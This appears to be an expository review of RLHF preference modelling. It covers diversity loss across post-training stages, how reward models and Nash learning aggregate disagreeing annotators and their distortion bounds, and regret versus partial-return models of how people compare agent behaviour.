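Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety across the training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models with published versions from each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

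| Model line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both model lines that used imitation, it removed more variety than preference training did, so the exponent in DPO's formula can explain at most part of the loss. DPO may have had a small effect in the Think line only because imitation had left little variety to remove. The training data also mattered. The Think models had imitated only two teacher models, while the Instruct models had learned from a broader mixture.

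Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Quality often improved as variety fell. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

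The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM. Many of these prompts concern contested values, where the case for matching is strongest. However, Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show which viewpoints disappeared.

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers vary less in formats meant for other software than in prose. The lost variety does no harm if the software needs a single correct value, but it matters for recommendations and simulated surveys.

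### Steering instead of randomizing

Matching assumes that the policy cannot tell what a user wants, but users often say what they want. A model that suggests recipes with meat by default can switch to vegan ones when a user mentions being vegan. If it does this reliably, a narrow default does little harm and the policy does not need to randomize.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether language models trained to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism against collectivism, could still take the other side when told to. The training used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side. The three models tested soon chose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions and became worse at taking the other side when told to. On most of the questions where they became worse, they also failed to recognize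 which answer expressed which side, although this does not show that one failure caused the other. For one of the models, Llama-3.1, brief training in recognition raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% and largely preserved the default. The initial training was deliberately one-sided, so the results do not show how much steerability ordinary post-training destroys.

Dierking and colleagues also propose that developers set a target for how often each perspective should appear, separately from the reward. The target applies only to prompts that call for several perspectives. It changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative probabilities of the answers within it, so a perspective doesn't appear more often just because it can be worded in more ways.

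Their practical method measures the mix of views across many prompts on the same theme, so a model doesn't have to change its stance whenever someone repeats a question, as it would if it had to match the mix on each prompt. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to the target while training the model for reward on another. A developer could set the target to the annotators' 70/30 split, or give B less than 30% if some of the choices of B look like mistakes.

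## Many people modelled as one noisy person

The standard reward model is fitted as if one person had made all the comparisons, so disagreement between annotators counts as noise in that person's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user". Even if every annotator follows the logistic rule exactly, the mythical user's ranking of the answers can differ from the ranking by the annotators' average utility.

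### A large group with mild preferences

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and annotators compare two answers, A and B. A majority mildly prefers A, and a minority strongly prefers B.

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chooses A at precision 5 | Chooses A at precision 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.75 | 0.25 | 92.4% | 56.2% |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone | 0.45 | 0.55 | 55.7% | 48.8% |

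B has the higher average utility at precisions of both 5 and 0.5, but at precision 5, A wins most comparisons and gets a fitted reward 0.23 higher than B's. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained policy gives A 91% of the time. At precision 0.5, B wins most comparisons, and a policy trained the same way gives B 61% of the time. The majority switches from B to A at a precision of about 2.6.

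A developer can cancel a change in precision by adjusting τ when everyone has the same utilities, but no value of τ can correct the change here because it reverses the order of the answers.

The reversal comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is nearly straight around zero and flattens out further away. At precision 0.5, both groups are on the straight part. The minority's preference is twice as strong and moves their choices about twice as far from an even split (12 percentage points, against 6 for the majority). At precision 5, the majority's choices are already 42 points from an even split, and the minority's cannot be more than 50 points away. The minority's stronger preference then makes little difference, so the larger group wins. If everyone chose with perfect precision, each comparison would be a plain vote, which A would win with 60%.

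Choices by noisier individuals can therefore reveal more about how strongly people feel, but only with far more data. A developer needs about 300 comparisons at precision 5, and about 7,300 at precision 0.5, for the winner's lead over an even split to be twice its standard error.

More data cannot remove the ambiguity. If everyone had a precision of 5 and valued A just 0.046 more than B, A would be the better answer and would win the same 55.7% of comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the same problem arises under any choice rule in which the probability of choosing an answer is not a straight-line function of the utility gap.

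### Why average utility?

The usual argument for adding up people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. If individuals and society both rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

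Not everyone accepts the sum of utilities as the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The sums are equal, but a more egalitarian rule, such as multiplying the utilities, favours the first answer.

Different people's utilities are also hard to put on one scale, because comparisons cannot separate precision from the size of a utility gap. The minority in the 60/40 example might care no more than the majority but choose twice as precisely, and then A would have the higher average utility. The results below avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same precision.

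### Ranking by share of wins

With more than two answers, the pooled reward model ranks them by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random from those sampled for comparison.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every answer. At the best fit, raising or lowering the reward of any answer y slightly must not improve the likelihood, which requires

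average over z of [P(y preferred to z) − σ(r(y) − r(z))] = 0

where z is the answer that y competes against. The first term averages to y's Borda score, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher reward always has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking when answers are ranked by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, instead of by reward.

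If all annotators share one utility function, the Borda ranking agrees with it. If they don't, the ranking tends to favour answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love. One of Shirali and colleagues' examples has three equally large groups judging summaries:

- One group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0.
- Another values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0.
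- The last values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0.

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1 compared with 1.33 for the other two. But at precision 1 it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of them, so the reward model ranks it first. Some people would welcome this compromise, while others would call it bland.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer samples each answer. In another of their examples, half the annotators value answers C, D and E at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. D has the highest average value. If E makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the rest are split evenly between C and D, D also has the highest learned reward, but if E makes up 4%, C overtakes it. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and the change in ranking would occur even with unlimited data.

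Near-duplicates change the sample in the same way, since each paraphrase of an answer adds another answer that the rest are compared with. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must decide how to measure closeness.

To show that such reversals occur outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda score ranked the third of the four options highest, while average utility was highest for the fourth, "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option came up for comparison also changed the Borda winner. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Shirali and colleagues inferred the utilities from each political group's responses by assuming a logit-type choice rule. The "true" average therefore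 depends on the kind of rationality assumption at issue.

Real reward models add another source of error because they score all answers with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward built as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A. This happens when misranking that pair lets the model fit other comparisons better.

### Majority votes and single labels

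A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote, and voting theorists often require that it come first. The Borda rule can violate this requirement. In the earlier three-answer example, A won both its majority votes, but B had the highest reward.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such a basic test. They attribute this to developers usually having only one annotator judge each pair, so every recorded split is 100 to 0. They prove that with exactly one label per pair, the reward model ranks an answer first if it wins all its comparisons.

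But this option wins only among the recorded labels, which may not represent the population. The theorem shows only that the reward model is faithful to those labels. In the 60/40 example at precision 5, a single annotator picks B 44% of the time, although most annotators' choices favour A.

When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), which puts A first in the three-answer example. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majority votes. Keeping only the majority's choice guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first, but it discards the size of each majority and any information that gave about strength of preference.

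### Nash learning from human feedback

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can represent this cycle, and a pooled reward model gives all three answers the same score.

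Nash learning from human feedback does without rewards. It looks for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

maximize over π:  min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, so no other policy is preferred to it more than half the time. In the circular example, it gives each answer a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery.

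When each player has a KL penalty, the solution is the quantal response equilibrium with a prior, described earlier. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyze this version in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They also trained two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data: a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that compares two answers directly. The direct judge picked the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning tests, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. On chat and safety, the two were within two percentage points of each other.

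Unlike a reward model, Nash learning cannot score an answer on its own, because the answer's value depends on what the opponent produces. The developer therefore has to find an equilibrium, usually through self-play, instead of maximizing a fixed target.

Nash learning also doesn't protect minorities or measure how much people care. Without a penalty, it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it too can cause preference collapse. In the 60/40 example at precision 5, it always gives A, as reward maximization does.

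### How much utility can training lose?

The advantage of Nash learning appears in the worst case, which Gölz and colleagues measure by distortion. For a given population, they divide the average utility of the best policy by the average utility of the policy that a method learns from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. A policy that always gives A in the 60/40 example has a ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. If the learned policy must stay within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, the best policy is chosen under the same limit.

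The paper calls β a temperature, but β multiplies the utility gap and therefore acts as a precision. The bounds use the factor

c(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.02 at precision 0.5 and 2.5 at precision 5, and approaches β/2 as precision grows.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | More than c(β) and at most c(β)²; at least about β when β is large | Grows at least exponentially with β; can be unlimited if the developer does not draw the two answers in a pair independently |
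| Nash learning | c(β) | c(β) |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least c(β) | At least c(β) |

The proof traps the logistic curve between two straight lines. For utility gaps from 0 to 1, the curve's height above one half is at most the gap times β/4, the slope at zero. It is at least the gap times s, where s = σ(β) − ½ is the slope of a line joining the curve's values at gaps of 0 and 1. From these two limits it follows that, for any person and any two answers x and y,

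P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(x) − s · u(y)

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds when we average over people and over the answers that two policies give. Write U for a policy's average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the best one, so

0 ≤ (β/4) · U(Nash) − s · U(best)

U(best)/U(Nash) is therefore at most (β/4)/s, which equals c(β). For standard training without a KL limit, the Borda winner is only known to do well against the average sampled answer, so the proof uses the inequality twice and the factor is squared.

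No method can guarantee a better ratio than c(β) from one comparison per person. An example with a precision of 5 and many answers shows why. About 11% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. Every comparison then splits 50/50, so no method can identify the special answer from the data, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

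A KL limit can make standard training much worse. Suppose that precision is 5, that 97% of people value answers X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, and that the other 3% value only Y, at 1. If Z makes up 99% of the sampled answers, the rewards for X and Y depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Y beats Z 3.6% of the time and X beats it 3.2% of the time, so Y gets the higher reward. Without a KL limit, this would not matter, because the policy would give Z. But if the policy must stay close to a reference policy that almost never gives Z, it can only choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y, even though X has more than six times Y's average utility. Nash learning would choose X, because X wins 71% of direct comparisons with Y.

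In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference policy gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. For RLHF with capped rewards, the new paper proves that over a representative range of penalties the distortion is roughly proportional to β times B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. With no mismatch, standard training is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

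How much this bound guarantees depends on where the comparisons come from. Developers who sample both answers from the reference policy have no mismatch, but many reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. B would have to be at least that large, so the bound would guarantee very little.

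These figures are all worst cases. Gölz and colleagues suggest a precision of about 4.6, at which a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. The guarantee for Nash learning is then 2.34, which they consider reasonable. Most populations will lose less, but the theorems do not quantify the difference.

### Keeping track of who chose what

Developers can recover much of the lost information by recording which choices came from the same person. The test from the previous section, asking each person the same question twice, would distinguish the two populations that both choose A 55.7% of the time at precision 5. In the 60/40 population, 91% of people would give the same answer both times, compared with only 51% in the population where everyone barely prefers A.

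Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. A developer could then optimize average utility or a more egalitarian goal. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But extra comparisons don't help a method that still pools them. Gölz and colleagues prove that c(β) remains a lower limit for both standard training and Nash learning, however many comparisons each person makes.

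Shirali and colleagues studied how much DPO can gain from knowing who made each choice. Matching each comparison with another by the same person allows an approximate correction. If people from every group label every pair of responses, a developer can use a consistent training loss, one that reaches the best policy for average utility as data increase. This loss uses only the comparisons on which all the groups agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use the others.

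In the 60/40 example, suppose a panel of three people from the majority and two from the minority compares A and B at precision 5. The odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than B are the product of the five people's individual odds, so the log odds are 5 × (3 × 0.5 − 2 × 1) = −2.5. Unanimous panels therefore choose B, which has the higher average utility, about 12 times as often as A. But only about one panel in 2,100 is unanimous, so almost all the data would go unused. Shirali and colleagues conclude that using all the data consistently requires separate reward models for different people, which take more resources to train and store.

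A system that knows something about its users can also give them different answers. In the 60/40 example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority raises average utility to 0.85, compared with at most 0.55 for any single answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that the developer specifies in advance and that may overlap, such as age groups and parents. The method extends ordinary Nash learning's c(β) guarantee from the whole population to every group at once, using one comparison per person, though small groups need more data. A group whose members share a favourite answer can get close to the best possible result.

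The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one noiseless comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so training for the population as a whole left the worst-off group with less than a coffee chosen at random would have. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgment after looking at some of the data, which may have favoured their method. Even so, the losses were small, although the theory gives no guarantee when choices carry no noise.

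## What annotators judge when they compare two behaviours

So far annotators have compared finished answers, whose value does not depend on what happens next. They may also have to compare unfinished behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot at work or two replies in the middle of a conversation. The developer then has to assume what people judge as well as how noisily they judge it. Even if people's choices follow the logistic rule exactly, fitting that rule to the wrong quantity can give the wrong reward.

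### One choice, three explanations

At each step of a task, an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r. V*(s) is the total reward it can expect from state s onwards if it acts optimally. Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage of the action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

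Suppose a clip shows an agent going from state s₀ to state s_T. Most methods for learning from clips assume that people compare partial return, the reward collected in the clip:

partial return = Σ rₜ

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far the actions fell short of the best available:

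regret = V*(s₀) − [Σ rₜ + V*(s_T)]

The expression in brackets is the reward in the clip plus the most that the agent can still expect after it. If chance affects the outcome, this version also counts good and bad luck. A second version leaves luck out by adding up the advantage lost with each action:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

By the second version, buying an overpriced lottery ticket is equally regrettable whether or not the ticket wins, while partial return favours the clip with the winning ticket. (Later work calls the first version, with its sign reversed, the "change in expected return" and keeps the word "regret" for the second.)

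Both versions assume that the agent will act perfectly after the clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace this perfect agent with the one the annotator expects. If b is the policy that the annotator believes the agent will follow after training, the annotator compares

believed advantage = Σ γᵗ · Aᵇ(sₜ, aₜ)

where Aᵇ is the advantage when the agent follows b afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. In all three models, the probability of choosing a clip is a logistic function of the difference between the clips, with lower regret counting as better.

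Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. The following numbers are invented to show how the three models differ. The car gets a reward of −1 for each minute of driving, +20 for arriving and −100 for going over the cliff. The cliff road takes two minutes and the inland road takes six. Each clip shows only the first minute, and the annotator thinks the car on the cliff road has a 10% chance of going over the edge in the second minute.

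| Quantity compared | Cliff road | Inland road | Likely choice at precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | Either, 50/50 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | Cliff road, 98% |
| Believed advantage | −8 | 0 | Inland road, over 99.9% |

A perfect driver would earn 20 − 2 = 18 on the cliff road and 20 − 6 = 14 inland. But the annotator expects the driver to fall from the cliff road one time in ten, which lowers the average there to 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 102 = 6, or 8 less than inland. The annotator prefers the inland road whenever they believe the chance of a fall is above one in 30. A developer who assumed that people compare regret would infer from this choice that the annotator likes long drives.

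Partial return and regret give the same choice probabilities if the environment is deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids the problem by having its simulated annotators compare whole trajectories.

### The delivery-van study

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either ended the game. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred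 hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model. The average negative log-likelihood was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because people could answer "same", which neither model can predict, but both models still left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

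A more direct test held the difference in partial return between the two clips constant. People still tended to choose the clip that left the van better placed, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were judging more than the reward in the clip.

The researchers then fitted a reward function under each assumption and calculated the best policy for it. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With roughly 18 to 90 choices to learn from, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced them, although the regret model's average return was nearly always slightly higher. In this task, the main benefit of describing people's choices better was therefore needing less data.

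Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons, in which some clips ended early, solely to help the partial return model. Without these comparisons, that model produced policies worse than random driving. The test also favoured the regret model, because the participants knew every reward and had practised the task. The regret model assumes that annotators can recognize a good move, and *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between the two, criticizes it for requiring them to know or estimate the advantage.

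People may also judge qualities that these formulas leave out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Partial return has nevertheless worked well in many applications. Knox and colleagues offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). Suppose people choose by regret but the developer assumes partial return. The developer fits a function g(s, a) whose sum over each clip explains the choices. Since people are comparing sums of advantages, the best-fitting g is the advantage function A*, which the developer then uses as if it were the reward.

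If g equals A* exactly, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. In every state the best action scores 0 and the others score less, so no policy can total more than 0. A policy reaches 0 only by always taking a best action, and those actions are also best under the true reward. In the cliff example, the cliff road scores 0 and the inland road −4, so a perfect driver still takes the cliff road. Learning can also be faster, because the score for each step already shows which action is best.

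The problem comes from estimating g. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine its zero point, and neither do comparisons between single answers. This matters over many steps because an agent that keeps going collects any constant added to g more times than one that finishes.

Take a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. When outcomes are certain, the advantage of a step is

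A* = r + V*(next state) − V*(current state)

The V* terms cancel around a loop, so a loop of k steps has a total advantage of −k. If the fitted function is too high by 1.5 at every step, the same loop earns 0.5k, and the policy can loop forever without reaching the goal. An error in the other direction makes the policy favour ending the episode, which is harmful if the task is meant to continue.

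Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the fitted function in 1,080 simulated runs. One treated it as a reward to accumulate, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that a constant error cannot affect. The returns differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the total score of the best loop predicted which use would do better. The mistake is therefore often harmless, but it can do severe harm.

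One remedy is to add zero-reward steps after the task ends, so that some clips contain a known zero point. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the best action's score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on the result that maximizing a learned advantage leads to an equivalent optimal policy. That result holds for the exact advantage, but it holds for an estimate only if the zero point is also right.

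The damage can be worse if people value where a clip ends without subtracting the value of where it started. Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy propose a choice model of this kind in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). As *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes it, people compare

bootstrapped return = Σ rₜ + V(s_T)

where V is the reward they anticipate after the clip. Suppose a developer fits this quantity to one-step clips and uses it as a reward. In the driving example, a car parked one minute from its destination has an anticipated reward of 19. Waiting there for a minute would earn −1 + 19 = 18 each time, while arriving would earn 19 only once, so the policy would wait for ever. A place that people value only as a way of reaching the destination would have become a goal in itself.

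Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer people's goals from such choices, whatever those people believe about the future. The formula suggests that this works because the anticipated rewards cancel when two clips end in the same state, so the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips.

### Conversations and half-finished solutions

Chatbot developers usually treat a reply as a single step and train the policy as though the conversation ended there. If annotators judge only the immediate reward of a reply, this training doesn't account for how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question may be useless by itself but lead to a better answer two turns later.

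Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the same procedure makes sense if annotators judge advantage, because advantage already includes the later turns. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then correct, and the developer can keep the code unchanged. The KL-penalized policy is also the same whether the scores are advantages or total values, since the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. The distinction would matter if developers treated the learned scores as rewards and added them up over a whole conversation.

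This interpretation assumes that annotators can foresee how a conversation will go. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that people judge half-finished reasoning by imagining how it will continue. Their training method, RePO, adds a term to DPO for the difference between the policy that generated the text and the optimal policy over the remaining steps. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) had argued for taking into account which policy produced each clip. A method that assumes every clip came from an optimal policy can wrongly attribute differences in the policies' skill to chance in the environment.

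RePO did better than DPO on most tests. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.1% with RePO and 44.5% with DPO. But it scored 63.9% with KTO, a method based on a different psychological theory, and neither KTO nor RePO was consistently better on the other tests.

These results are weak evidence of how people judge unfinished text, because the preference data were synthetic. Each mathematics training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution, so nobody had to imagine how either would continue. RePO may be a useful training method for reasons unrelated to human regret.

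### When annotators misjudge the agent

An annotator who assumes perfect driving will recommend the cliff road even to a car that cannot stay on it. Dandekar and colleagues therefore ask what annotators *should* believe about the agent. They call a belief ideal if training on the choices it leads the annotator to make produces the best policy obtainable from the available clips. Assuming perfection is ideal if the comparisons are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy, but it may not be ideal for a limited agent.

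Agent-labeler disagreement, written δ, is the difference between the value that the annotator gives an action and its value under the ideal belief. If the two disagree about one action in one state, Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss by

J(trained policy) ≥ J(best obtainable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is expected discounted return. The theorem covers clips of a single step and assumes that annotators make no random errors. It also assumes that the policy has a separate entry for every state, always takes the same action in a given state and respects every recorded preference. A neural network does not meet these conditions, since a correction in one state can change its behaviour in others.

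With γ = 0.9 and a disagreement of δ = 1, the loss is at most 10, which is what the agent would lose by making the mistake at every step. A more precise bound multiplies δ by the share of discounted time the agent spends in the state where the disagreement occurs. If that share is 2%, the bound falls to 0.2. With several disagreements, the simple bound uses the largest.

The proof also requires the ideal belief to be accurate about how much worse the mistaken choice is, which the definition does not guarantee. In the cliff example, any believed risk above one in 30 favours the inland road, so every such belief counts as ideal if that road is best. An annotator who puts the risk at 3.2% values the cliff road only 0.16 more than they would under the nearest ideal belief. But if the real risk is 10%, the cliff road is worse than the inland road by 8. It is safer to read the bound as a claim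 about departures from an accurate belief.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of one edge, with two cliff squares between them. The agent takes a random action some percentage of the time, and the simulated annotators assume a percentage that may be wrong. The table gives the average return after training on the annotators' choices.

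| Noise the annotators assume | Agent with 0% noise | Agent with 10% noise | Agent with 30% noise | Agent with 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For an agent with 50% noise, the return is −8.45 if annotators assume perfect action and −7.36 if they assume the true noise level. Dandekar and colleagues explain that annotators who expect too little noise teach the agent to walk near the cliff, where it often falls. Assuming the true noise level also gives the best return at 0% and 30% noise, though the margin at 30% is small.

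The column for 10% noise is an exception to the pattern. Annotators who assume no noise produce a return of 3.11 there, more than twice the 1.47 from annotators who correctly assume 10% noise. Assuming 10% noise gives a lower return than assuming none in all four columns, and for the noisiest agent the return drops from −8.45 to −10.91. Something other than the accuracy of the belief must affect these results, perhaps how well the training method learns from each set of choices. The simulation supports the claim that assuming perfection can be harmful, but not that a more accurate belief always helps.

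### Can a video change people's choices?

To find out whether real annotators take an agent's abilities into account, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study of simulated driving. After applying attention checks and randomly removing a few people to balance the groups, they analysed 138 participants, 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely and overtaking a slower vehicle. Another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. The control group saw no video.

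Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but the driving in one was faster and would be riskier for a car that could not repeat it exactly. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and waited behind in the other.

People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the unsafe video and 0.847 for the safe one), so we can't tell whether one video or both caused the difference.

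The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues say that less confident answers in online studies often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. But watching a video of a car crashing may also change people's confidence, in which case the filter would keep different kinds of answers in different groups.

The videos may have worked by changing participants' beliefs about this particular car, but seeing crashes could also have made them more cautious about driving in general. Right after the videos, participants wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the safety concerns in their answers. Those who had seen crashes expressed more concern, which fits both explanations. The study did not train a policy on the participants' choices, so it does not show whether more accurate beliefs would have produced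 a better driving policy.

### Fitting people to the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people compare clips so that their choices would fit a preference model, whereas developers normally look for a model that fits people. They taught participants the rewards in the delivery-van game so they could check the choices against a known reward function.

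In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret. Participants did not have to use the number, but their choices became more consistent with it. The experiment was a proof of concept, because a developer can calculate these numbers only if they already know the reward.

The second experiment used examples and practice to teach people to calculate either partial return or regret. A follow-up trained them on the van game and then tested them on a spaceship game. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). A final version added tunnels that sent the van to random places, so that a good decision could turn out badly by luck, or a bad one well.

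| What changed | Intended quantity | People in the group | Did choices fit it better than the control group's? | Were learned policies near-optimal more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on another game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
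| Training on another game | Regret | 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training for regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired, since the group trained for regret reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group. The control group's choices were also already closer to regret than the trained group's choices were to partial return, which left less room for improvement. In the tunnel game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was intended to make people think about change in expected return, but it moved their choices significantly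 towards regret instead.

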